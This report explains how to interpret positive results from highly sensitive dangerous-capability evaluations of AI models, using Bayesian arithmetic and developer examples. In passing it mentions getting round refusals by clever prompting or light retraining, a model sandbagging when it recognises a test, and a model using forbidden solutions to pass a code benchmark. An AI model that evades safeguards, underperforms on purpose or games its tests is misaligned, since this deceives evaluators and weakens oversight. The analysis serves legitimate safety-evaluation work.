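# Interpreting positive results from highly sensitive dangerous-capability evaluations

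## What a highly sensitive capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as planning the production of a pathogen or breaking into a protected computer network. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Many of the tests are highly sensitive because their designers want to catch every dangerous model and accept that the tests will also flag some harmless ones. A result is positive if it meets the threshold the developer chose in advance as a sign of a dangerous capability. A positive result from a highly sensitive test can be hard to interpret.

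One example is Anthropic's test results for its model Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In one group of tests, the model attempted six computational-biology tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens. Outside specialists had helped to set a lower and an upper mark for each task, and Anthropic could rule out the dangerous capability if the model scored below the lower mark. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower mark on all six tasks. Anthropic still judged that it fell short of the ASL-4 threshold, at which the company's safety policy called for stronger protections. It based this judgement on risk modelling and on the findings of more than a dozen experts who had probed the model for help with biological weapons. The experts found the model good at summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but also overconfident, inclined to invent citations and poor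 at telling strong ideas from implausible ones.

The two findings can both be true if a dangerous model would certainly pass the six tasks and a harmless one might pass them too. Whether this condition holds depends on how the test works.

### The basic terms

Developers almost never test a harm directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical paper from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as a measurement on "proxy tasks", which stand in for something nobody can safely observe. For example, researchers can check whether an AI model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, because they cannot watch whether the amateur builds a biological weapon with it.

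Evaluators use the proxy task to place the model relative to a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies' policies share such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, for instance, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached only the first. An alert threshold is a lower level that triggers closer examination. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model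 Card*, a third-party record of Google's disclosure.

Uplift is how much more likely, faster or cheaper a person's success is with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points. Google uses this comparison in its misuse thresholds, which count only harm beyond a baseline without generative AI.

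Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance, can change a score substantially. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 speed up a piece of low-level computer code, the best result was 190 times the original speed with the company's usual scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work in steps) and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold gain with about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold gain with about 40, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from just below the 8-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

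Sensitivity and specificity are terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of models with the dangerous capability that the test flags, and specificity is the share of models without it that the test clears. If four of ten models have the capability, a test that flags all four and three of the other six has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%.

A rule-out evaluation relies on high sensitivity. It tests for something necessary for harm, so failure is reassuring but success is inconclusive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a hypothetical example. A developer sets the threshold on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting at 60%, the average score for science undergraduates. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because the questions are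 probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer has to test further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to state whether they set such thresholds before or after running the test, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be biased towards the preferred answer.

A rule-in evaluation is hard enough that success is strong evidence of the dangerous capability, and few exist. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) sketches one for biology, a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor, and the rest have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, the use of a secure laboratory that resembles a garage setup, and perhaps three months, and has to find the protocol,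 buy the equipment and learn the manual skills alone. Righetti concedes that the trial may be impractical or unethical, and that people would still argue about whether drastic action is justified if 5% of participants succeed or only if 50% do.

The two designs differ in whether they test a necessary or a sufficient capability. Knowing how to rescue a failed experiment may be necessary for making a pathogen, but it is not sufficient, because the maker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Failing a test of a necessary skill can therefore show that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing cannot show that the model has it. Even a failure rules out the danger only if experts have identified the right obstacle. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that fails at inventing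 new biological threats but still helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

### Five choices that make a test sensitive

Evaluators can raise the sensitivity of a test in several ways, and each changes what a positive result means.

The most common way to make a test highly sensitive is to measure prerequisites instead of the whole task. Barnett and Thiergart set out the reasoning for this step by step in *Declare and Justify* (2024) and examine it in a later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Evaluators list the ways a future model could cause harm, work out which precursor capabilities would appear before the dangerous ones, design proxy tasks for those precursors, and try to get the model to do them. A positive result removes one reason for thinking the model harmless. How much that matters depends on how many other reasons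 remain, which the score does not measure. Anthropic had this problem with a set of "creative biology" questions. Opus 4.6 scored 60%, and biology PhDs scored 14% in a preliminary trial on some of the questions. The company expected a model that did badly to be useless for inventing new weapons, but could not say what score would count as a pass.

Another choice is to count any success among many attempts. In its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, Anthropic ran 30 trials of each evaluation and in most cases reported the maximum. On a forecasting problem of medium difficulty, the model passed the threshold in a single trial. Scoring this way makes sense because an attacker can also try thirty times and keep the best answer, provided that he can recognise it. But a model that succeeds on one try in twenty has a nearly 80% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty independent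 tries, so a positive result under this rule shows that the model can succeed, but not how often. In the same set of tests, Anthropic scored a group of 45 hard software problems by averaging over ten trials and required the model to solve more than half. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just under the threshold of 22.5. Had Anthropic counted every problem that the model solved at least once, the total could not have been lower than 21.24 and might well have crossed the threshold. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, guidance from an AI security company, recommends a middle course of repeating every test and plotting the success rate against the difficulty of the task.

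Counting single successes also uses the word "capability" loosely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account from earlier work, in which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One pass in thirty does not meet that definition. This report uses the term "trace capability" for success that is rare, partial or dependent on help from the test.

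Evaluators may also remove the safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test looks the same as an inability. Many developers therefore keep what the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-refusal models", which have fewer restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous subject. The forum argues that even attackers with few resources can often get round refusals by wording prompts cleverly or retraining the model a little. A positive result from a low-refusal model indicates what someone could get out of the model after defeating its safeguards. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat requires separate tests.

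Hints and tools have a similar effect. For its six biology tasks, Anthropic gave the model a closed computing environment with programs already installed for comparing gene sequences and predicting how proteins fold, and it gave partial credit for incomplete solutions. Such programs hardly matter if an attacker could download them in an afternoon, but if a hint contains a step that an attacker would have had to discover alone, the positive result partly reflects the knowledge of the person who wrote the hint. Tests with human participants have the same problem because the organisers have to state a goal and provide a laboratory and materials, which removes obstacles that, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a real attacker would face.

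The last choice is to set the alarm below the level of concern. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, gives three reasons for such a margin: the company may not have elicited everything the model can do, it may need months of warning before a model reaches the real threshold, and people may find better elicitation methods after release. A positive result then means that the model may be near the real threshold, or that the alarm may be set too low. Under Google's framework, if a model sets off an alert while its capabilities are still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold.

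These choices affect specificity differently. Removing safeguards corrects an underestimate, since a model that completes a dangerous task without refusals was already able to complete it. Good tools do the same if attackers also have them. Easy prerequisites and low alarm thresholds catch more dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones, which lowers specificity. Developers often accept this because, in the Frontier Model Forum's reasoning, missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary extra test. This is a sound reason to investigate a positive result, but a weaker reason to believe it.

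### What a positive can mean

A positive result is consistent with at least six states of affairs, here in order of strength.

| Meaning of the positive | What has happened | Evidence needed to go one step further |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the test | The model scored a pass without doing the task | A check of the transcripts and the scoring that confirms a real success |
| Trace capability | The model succeeded rarely, partly or with help | A high success rate over many runs, without hints or partial credit |
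| Command of one component | The model reliably does one step of the harmful task | A test of the whole chain, in which each step has to build on the one before |
| Operational capability | The model reliably completes the whole task, or a harmless stand-in for it, under realistic conditions | A comparison with people who have only existing tools |
| Uplift over existing tools | People do better with the model than without it | Estimates of who would try, what else would stop them and how well the safeguards hold |
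| Added real-world risk | Serious harm becomes more likely because the model exists | Monitoring after release, to correct the estimate |

The lowest rung has a real example. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of its code-optimization test, and an automatic score can't account for how a result was reached unless someone has built in a check for that. Specialists from Anthropic and its partner read the transcripts for the six biology tasks, so a simple scoring error is less likely there.

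Repeated success distinguishes command of a component from trace capability. On BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of bioinformatics research, the best models tended to succeed in all five attempts or in none on problems that human experts could solve, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*. On problems that most experts could not solve, a much larger share of the correct answers came from problems that a model had solved only once or twice in five attempts. Two models could therefore have the same average accuracy on such a test but differ greatly in what a user could rely on them to do.

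Biology tests most often stop at the step from one component to the whole task. In Righetti's example, a model correctly diagnoses why an expert's experiment failed, but a layperson might not know what to ask it and might lack the manual skill to act on the answer. Someone who has never used a pipette can measure the wrong volume or contaminate the tip, even with accurate advice. One reader of Righetti's essay objected that this is weak protection, since high-school interns learn to pipette and many people have worked in a laboratory for a month. Righetti and the reader can both be right, because they have different attackers in mind.

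Models do not always reach the levels in the table in order. A model can have operational capability and offer no uplift. If participants with and without AI both succeed in Righetti's trial, for example, the result is alarming, but safeguards on the model would do little about it. Conversely, a model that commands only one component may give real uplift to a person who already has all the others. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), compares the harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a partly built ladder. A novice, a trained microbiologist and a state programme start on different rungs, so the same contribution from a model may carry one of them to the gate and leave another far below it. A test can therefore establish uplift only for a certain kind of actor on a certain task.

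There is no agreed method for the final step, estimating added risk from uplift. The Frontier Model Forum describes attempts to multiply measured uplift by the number of potential attackers, their likelihood of trying and their chance of success in real conditions, and acknowledges that all such attempts require a great deal of judgement. A positive test result is one of several inputs to that calculation, and usually not the most uncertain.

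### A success is a lower bound

A genuine success shows that the model can do at least what the test required. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound and regard it as one of the few things that evaluations can establish conclusively. A failure doesn't establish that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt or tool might have turned it into a success. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a benchmark's set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. On the statistical side, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely rigorous evidence that it cannot.

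The lower bound holds only for the tested task, with the test's tools and scoring rule, as Barnett and Thiergart note. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set of cybersecurity problems, evaluators can expect about 60% on further questions from that set. In a real attack, the model may do worse than its score, because the network may have defenders, unfamiliar software and no indication of where the flaw lies. It may also do better, because an attacker can choose a method or target that the evaluators never considered.

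The same positive result can therefore underestimate what the model can do and overestimate the danger. The six biology tasks allow both readings. Opus 4.6 can do at least what it did in those tasks, and the code-speeding result gives some reason to think that a better scaffold would draw out more. But the tasks took place entirely on a computer with the right software in place, while a pathogen has to work in the physical world. To choose between the two readings, evaluators need evidence from conditions closer to the harm, which more passes on the same six tasks cannot provide.

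## How to calculate what a positive result shows

How much a positive result should raise concern depends on the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the prior, which is the probability, before testing, that the model has the dangerous capability. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and the model might have a prior of 10%. These numbers and the variations on them below are illustrative, because developers almost never publish such figures for their own tests.

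### From a result to a probability

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability. The test flags 95 of them and misses 5. Of the 900 models without the capability, it clears 630 and flags 270. So 95 of the 365 flagged models (26%) have the capability, compared with 5 of the 635 cleared models (less than 1%).

Medical statisticians call the 26% the positive predictive value. As a formula:

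P(capable, given a positive) = (sensitivity × prior) / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27), or about 0.26. The positive result has made the capability more than twice as likely as before, but the model still probably lacks it. The 95% figure is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, so it isn't the probability that a flagged model is dangerous.

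The probability that a positive result is correct depends heavily on the prior. The last column is for a follow-up test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Prior | After a negative | After a positive | After a positive and a positive follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 26% | 74% |
| 30% | 3% | 58% | 92% |
| 50% | 7% | 76% | 96% |

A real medical example has figures close to these. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 74.4% for an AI system that reads brain scans. If 10% of patients have the condition, 28% of the system's positives are correct, and if half of them have it, 78% are. In the study's own test set, where 89% of patients had the condition, 97% of positives were correct. A clinic that sees mostly healthy scans would greatly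 overestimate the reliability of its positives if it relied on that last figure.

The prior for a new AI model is a judgement based on how earlier models did, how much general ability has risen since then and what experts have seen the model do. There is no base rate to count, as there is when a hospital records how many of its patients have a disease. Two people who agree about the test can therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the same positive result. Someone who starts at 1% should end at 3%, and someone who starts at 50% should end at 76%.

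### Likelihood ratios

The same calculation can be done with odds, which separates the effect of the test result from what each person believed beforehand. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a positive is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity), here 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. Multiplying the prior odds by 3.2 gives about 0.35 to 1, which is a probability of 26%, as before. For a negative, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07, so a negative divides the odds by 14. A negative therefore changes the odds much more than a positive does, as it should in an evaluation designed to rule out a capability.

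The false-positive rate limits how much any positive result can show. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the likelihood ratio of a reproduced harmful output as one divided by the procedure's false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 30%, the ratio is 3.3, and higher sensitivity cannot raise it further. If the example test caught every dangerous model rather than 95% of them, a positive would raise the probability to 27% rather than 26%. If its specificity instead rose from 70% to 95%, a positive would raise the probability to 68%.

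A high success rate is not evidence of danger by itself. Kaur considers a procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of safe ones. Its result doesn't help the evaluator tell which kind of model they have. Kaur makes this point about failed attacks, but it also holds for successful ones, since 0.9 / 0.9 is 1 and multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them. A report that gives only the attack success rate omits the comparison needed to interpret it.

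### Adding a follow-up test

Suppose the developer now runs the follow-up test on all 365 flagged models. With a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 76 of the 95 dangerous ones, and with a specificity of 90%, it flags 27 of the 270 harmless ones. Of the 103 models flagged by both tests, 76 have the capability, so a second positive raises the probability from 26% to 74%. A negative follow-up lowers it to 7%, slightly below the initial 10%. That is reassuring, but the follow-up also misses 19 dangerous models that the sensitive test caught.

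These figures hold only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which they may well not do. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where a model could read the required answer in the plotting code without running the analysis. A follow-up test built from similar tasks would wrongly pass many of the same models.

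At 90% specificity, the follow-up would wrongly flag 90 of the 900 harmless models. If its mistakes are independent of the sensitive test's, 27 of those 90 are among the 270 harmless models that the sensitive test had already flagged. If the two tests share their flaw completely, all 90 are among the 270. A second positive then leaves 76 dangerous models among 166, or 46%, compared with 74% for independent tests. The follow-up's likelihood ratio has fallen from 8 to 2.4, although its published sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In the extreme case, where the follow-up is the same test again and every model gets the same result as before, the probability stays at 26%.

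### One success in many attempts

Under an any-success rule, where one success is enough for a positive, more attempts mean more positives. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that the attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. A developer's report that an old model failed and a new one passed therefore shows very little if the new model had twenty times as many attempts. Scoring errors add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly passes one answer in 200, then over 200 attempts it will flag a model with no ability about 63% of the time.

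If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 0.5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. An attacker would need about 36 attempts on average to succeed at the top of that range, and nearly 8,000 at the bottom. The usual shortcut for error bars relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the estimate as following a bell curve, and gives a range from −0.5% to 1.5%. But a rate cannot be negative, and the exact upper limit is almost twice as high. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the shortcut for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

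Under an any-success rule, a positive result can even be evidence for a lower harm rate. Kaur compares two possible harm rates for a model, 1% and 0.5%, after 520 prompts. Evaluators would expect about five harmful outputs at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower rate. If they see only one, the result is positive, but the lower rate becomes almost seven times more likely relative to the higher one.

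Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on how much time and money an attempt takes and whether the attacker can tell that it worked. Someone using a model to break into a computer can run each suggested exploit automatically and see at once whether it gives access. At a minute per attempt, the average wait for a success is under two hours, although the failures may alert a defender. If each attempt takes a week of laboratory work, the average wait is about two years. An attacker who cannot recognise a correct answer gains nothing from asking again, because picking at random from 200 answers, two of them correct, still gives a 1% chance of success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) finds that taking more samples on a hard question can lead a reasoning system to a worse answer, and identifies correlation between the samples as one limit on the method.

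Correlation also makes the formula unreliable, because the formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Suppose a model solves one task in a hundred every time and the other 99 never. Its average is 1%, but retrying any of those 99 tasks 200 times produces nothing. Real models fall between this case and full independence. In a text on measuring AI, the Stanford AIMS Lab cites a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that failures on any single problem shrink exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems shrinks more slowly, along a power law. A published average therefore doesn't reliably predict how much retrying will help on the task an attacker cares about.

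Evaluators can correct for clustered attempts by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each related group and ρ is how strongly results within a group resemble each other. Kaur applies this standard adjustment to safety benchmarks. With groups of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, 200 attempts carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. Kaur would count even more strictly when experts probe a model by hand, treating a hundred messages from one expert, each sent in response to the last answer, as one trial.

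Developers often omit the details needed for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which produced a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user who sent one of those 4 prompts would have received a harmful answer.

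### Several tests at once

Running many different tests increases the chance of a false alarm for the same reason that many attempts do. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 10%, and investigates a model if any of them is positive. A harmless model has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of testing negative on all ten, so 65% of harmless models test positive at least once. If all ten tests measure the same capability, and at least one is always positive when a model has it, the likelihood ratio for getting any positive result is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. Such a result raises a 10% prior probability that the model has the capability to only about 15%.

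One remedy is to make each test stricter. With a false-positive rate of 1% per test, fewer than 10% of harmless models would test positive on at least one of the ten tests, but the stricter tests would also miss more of the dangerous models. A less drastic remedy is to require several positives. Only about 7% of harmless models would test positive on three or more of the ten original tests.

The calculations for both remedies assume that the tests are independent. When tests share flaws, their false alarms tend to fall on the same models, so fewer harmless models set off any alarm, but those that do tend to set off several. Agreement between tests is then weaker evidence. If each of the six computational-biology tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 passed the lower mark had the accuracy of the example test, and the six were independent, six positives would multiply the odds by about 1,000 and raise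 a prior of 10% to 99%. That result would be far too confident, because the tasks called on overlapping skills and gave the model much the same software, so a harmless model good enough to pass one was more likely than other harmless models to pass the rest. Six passes are stronger evidence than one, but nobody has published the data needed to calculate how much stronger.

### Testing against a tolerated rate

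In their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test whether a model succeeds at a task often enough to matter, rather than whether it can ever succeed, as an any-success rule does. The evaluator first chooses a tolerated success rate, p₀, and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. After n independent attempts with k successes, the evaluator rejects this assumption only if k or fewer successes would have been very unlikely under it. This is a one-sided test because it tests only whether the rate is below p₀.

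With p₀ at 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model, the evaluator needs at least 299 attempts if none succeeds and 473 if one does. Two hundred attempts are too few even with no successes, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 200 in about 13% of cases. To show that the rate is above 1%, the evaluator would need at least six successes in 200 attempts. With five or fewer, the evaluator can't conclude that the rate is above 1% or below it.

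Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported the absence of a capability had too few trials to support the claim at the success rates their policy conclusions implied. Evaluators can reduce the number of trials needed by using a sequential test, in which they update the likelihood ratio after each attempt and stop once it is decisive either way. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

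They also derive two corrections for testing several capabilities together. Both limit the risk of wrongly declaring a capability absent. If a model succeeds at exactly the tolerated rate on each of ten capabilities, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of this error on each, the chance of making it at least once is 40% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each claim of absence then requires 528 attempts without a success instead of 299.

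The paper is about negative claims, but the method also changes how to read positives. Suppose a model succeeds once in 500 attempts. Under an any-success rule this is a positive, and if the success is genuine, it refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task at all. Under the one-sided test, the same result supports the conclusion that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. Both conclusions can be true because the two rules test different claims, but a developer who has not chosen the threshold p₀ (1% here) in advance can report whichever is more convenient. The choice of p₀ should depend on how easily an attacker can retry, and 1% might be far too lenient for software exploits and needlessly strict for a step that takes weeks.

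The method also shows that a short retest is weak grounds for dismissing a positive result. If a model succeeds once and then fails 50 further attempts, the success may not have been a fluke, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 about 60% of the time.

### Limits of the calculation

These calculations assume that the sensitivity and specificity are known. To measure them, an evaluator needs models that another method has already shown to have or lack the capability, much as doctors use a biopsy to check the result of a scan. Such a check is rarely available for dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to say definitively whether a model has reached one.

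Kaur proposes measuring sensitivity on a reference model that is known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests flag these models. The measured sensitivity would be too high if the model under test recognises an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. If that cut the real sensitivity of the example test from 95% to 60%, a positive would still raise the probability from 10% to 18%, but a negative would lower it only to 6%, compared with less than 1% at the original sensitivity. Kaur considers specificity harder to measure because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable.

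Estimating a test's sensitivity takes a lot of work even in a favourable case. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that search evaluation transcripts for flaws in the tests, and compared the scanners with human graders. They calculated that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed flaws, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a flaw. They struggled to find that many flaws, and their estimates had wide margins of error. Measuring the sensitivity of a dangerous-capability test to the same standard would require about 100 models with a confirmed dangerous capability, and no such collection exists.

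Their results also show the effect of the prior in real data. One scanner, which looked for answers left where the model could find them, had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. Another, which looked for broken tools, had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 89%. But broken tools were much rarer, and the published scores imply that only about one in six of the second scanner's flags was correct, compared with about two in five for the first scanner.

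Models do not divide neatly into those that have a capability and those that lack it, although the calculation above assumes they do. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what the capability is and how it appears in a test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models danger as a continuous level rather than as present or absent, with tests for different levels of severity and a chance of detection that varies with the level.

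This matters most for models close to the dangerous level. Suppose that 300 of the 900 harmless models are just short of that level and that the test flags 80% of them, but only 5% of the 600 weaker ones. That makes 240 plus 30, the same 270 false alarms as before, so the specificity is still 70%. But if evaluators already know that a model is near or above the dangerous level, the false-positive rate that applies to it is 80%. A positive then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises a prior of 10% to just 12%. Such a model probably deserves a higher prior, but because of what the evaluators already knew, not because of the test result. New frontier models are often in this position, so a specificity measured on old, weak models will make positives from new ones look more informative than they are.

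Because these inputs are so uncertain, a range reflects what evaluators know better than a single figure does. If they know only that the example test's specificity is between 50% and 90%, a positive result raises the probability from the prior of 10% to between 17% and 51%. How high the probability must be before a developer acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Developers would narrow the range if they ran their sensitive tests on models that are nearly as capable as the newest ones but have shown no sign of danger in wide use, and published how many the tests flagged.

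## The view that a positive result calls for precaution

A developer who gets a positive result from a highly sensitive test can no longer say that the test has ruled out the dangerous capability. On the precautionary view, this alone is reason enough to strengthen the safeguards, even if the developer doesn't think the model is probably dangerous. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and inconvenience some users, but the developer can remove them later, whereas people may die if a dangerous model is released without stronger safeguards.

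### The cost rule

Comparing expected costs turns this argument into a rule. Suppose that the model has the dangerous capability with probability p. L is the loss to expect if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, C is the cost of the safeguards, and r is the share of the loss that they prevent. Without safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, the developer pays C for certain and still faces the part of the loss that they fail to prevent, which is p(1 − r)L. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

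C + p(1 − r)L < pL

This simplifies to:

p > C / (rL)

If safeguards that cost 1 unit would prevent half of a 100-unit loss, the cut-off is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. A developer should then apply them even to a model that has a 97% chance of being harmless, because the remaining 3% is above the cut-off.

L is smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because a capable model does no harm unless somebody successfully misuses it. If an attack would do 100,000 units of damage and a capable, unprotected model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to one, L is 100. Nobody knows the probability of an attack well, and the cut-off depends heavily on it. The table gives the cut-off for p when C is 1.

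| Share of the loss prevented | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

Two people can therefore agree about what a test result shows and still disagree about whether to act on it. Someone who thinks that few attackers would ever use a chatbot to make a pathogen, and that most of those would fail, is using the left-hand column, while someone thinking of a pandemic is using the right-hand one.

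The rule also makes "no longer ruled out" more precise. A positive changes the decision only if the prior lies between about 0.6% and 2%. Below that range, the probability stays under the 2% cut-off even after a positive. Above it, the developer already has reason to add safeguards. In the previous section's example, a positive raised the probability from 10% to 26%, but the prior was already above the cut-off, so only a negative could have changed the decision. This holds for priors up to about 22%, beyond which the probability stays over 2% even after a negative.

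A single negative follow-up test may therefore not be enough to justify removing the safeguards. In the earlier example, such a test lowered the probability to 7%, still more than three times the cut-off.

The rule sets a higher cut-off for more drastic measures, so the precautionary view is strongest when the precaution is fairly cheap. If keeping the model off the market costs 40 units and prevents the whole loss, the cut-off for choosing this over an unprotected release is 40%. A probability of 26% would justify safeguards but not cancelling the release.

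### The cost of waiting

A developer could wait for better evidence before paying for safeguards. Suppose that a more conclusive test takes six months, that the loss of 100 units would build up evenly over a year, and that the model is on sale in the meantime. At a probability of 26%, waiting exposes the public to an expected preventable loss of 0.26 × 0.5 × 50, or 6.5 units, and saves the developer at most the 1 unit that the safeguards cost. Holding the model back until the test is finished avoids this exposure, but delays the model's benefits by six months.

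Safeguards also take time to build. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on its ASL-3 safeguards, the level above its baseline protections, when its newest model did not yet require them. Anthropic's shorter account, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, describes the work. The company trained classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set up a bug bounty for people who could defeat them. It also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A company could hardly do all this in the weeks between a positive result and a planned release.

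The risk of theft adds to the case for acting early. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recover the copy if a later test shows that the model is dangerous. Precautions taken after a false alarm are easier to reverse. For example, Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust its ASL-3 protections if it found that the model had not passed the relevant threshold.

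Even a developer with mature safeguards needs time to find the gaps in them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and found that OpenAI's corrected version refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one of several layers of safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

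### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, the first time it had used this level for a model. The designation was precautionary, meaning that Anthropic treated the model as having crossed a capability threshold because the evidence could not rule this out. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required the protections. Its policy placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe, requiring stronger safeguards both when a model had reached the threshold and when the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

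Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the decision in similar terms in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. The risk he described was that a novice terrorist could use the model to make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a more alarming remark of his from the same article. He said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The statements are compatible, since something a company cannot rule out might be possible, but a reader who saw only the remark about COVID would probably think the result was much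 stronger than it was.

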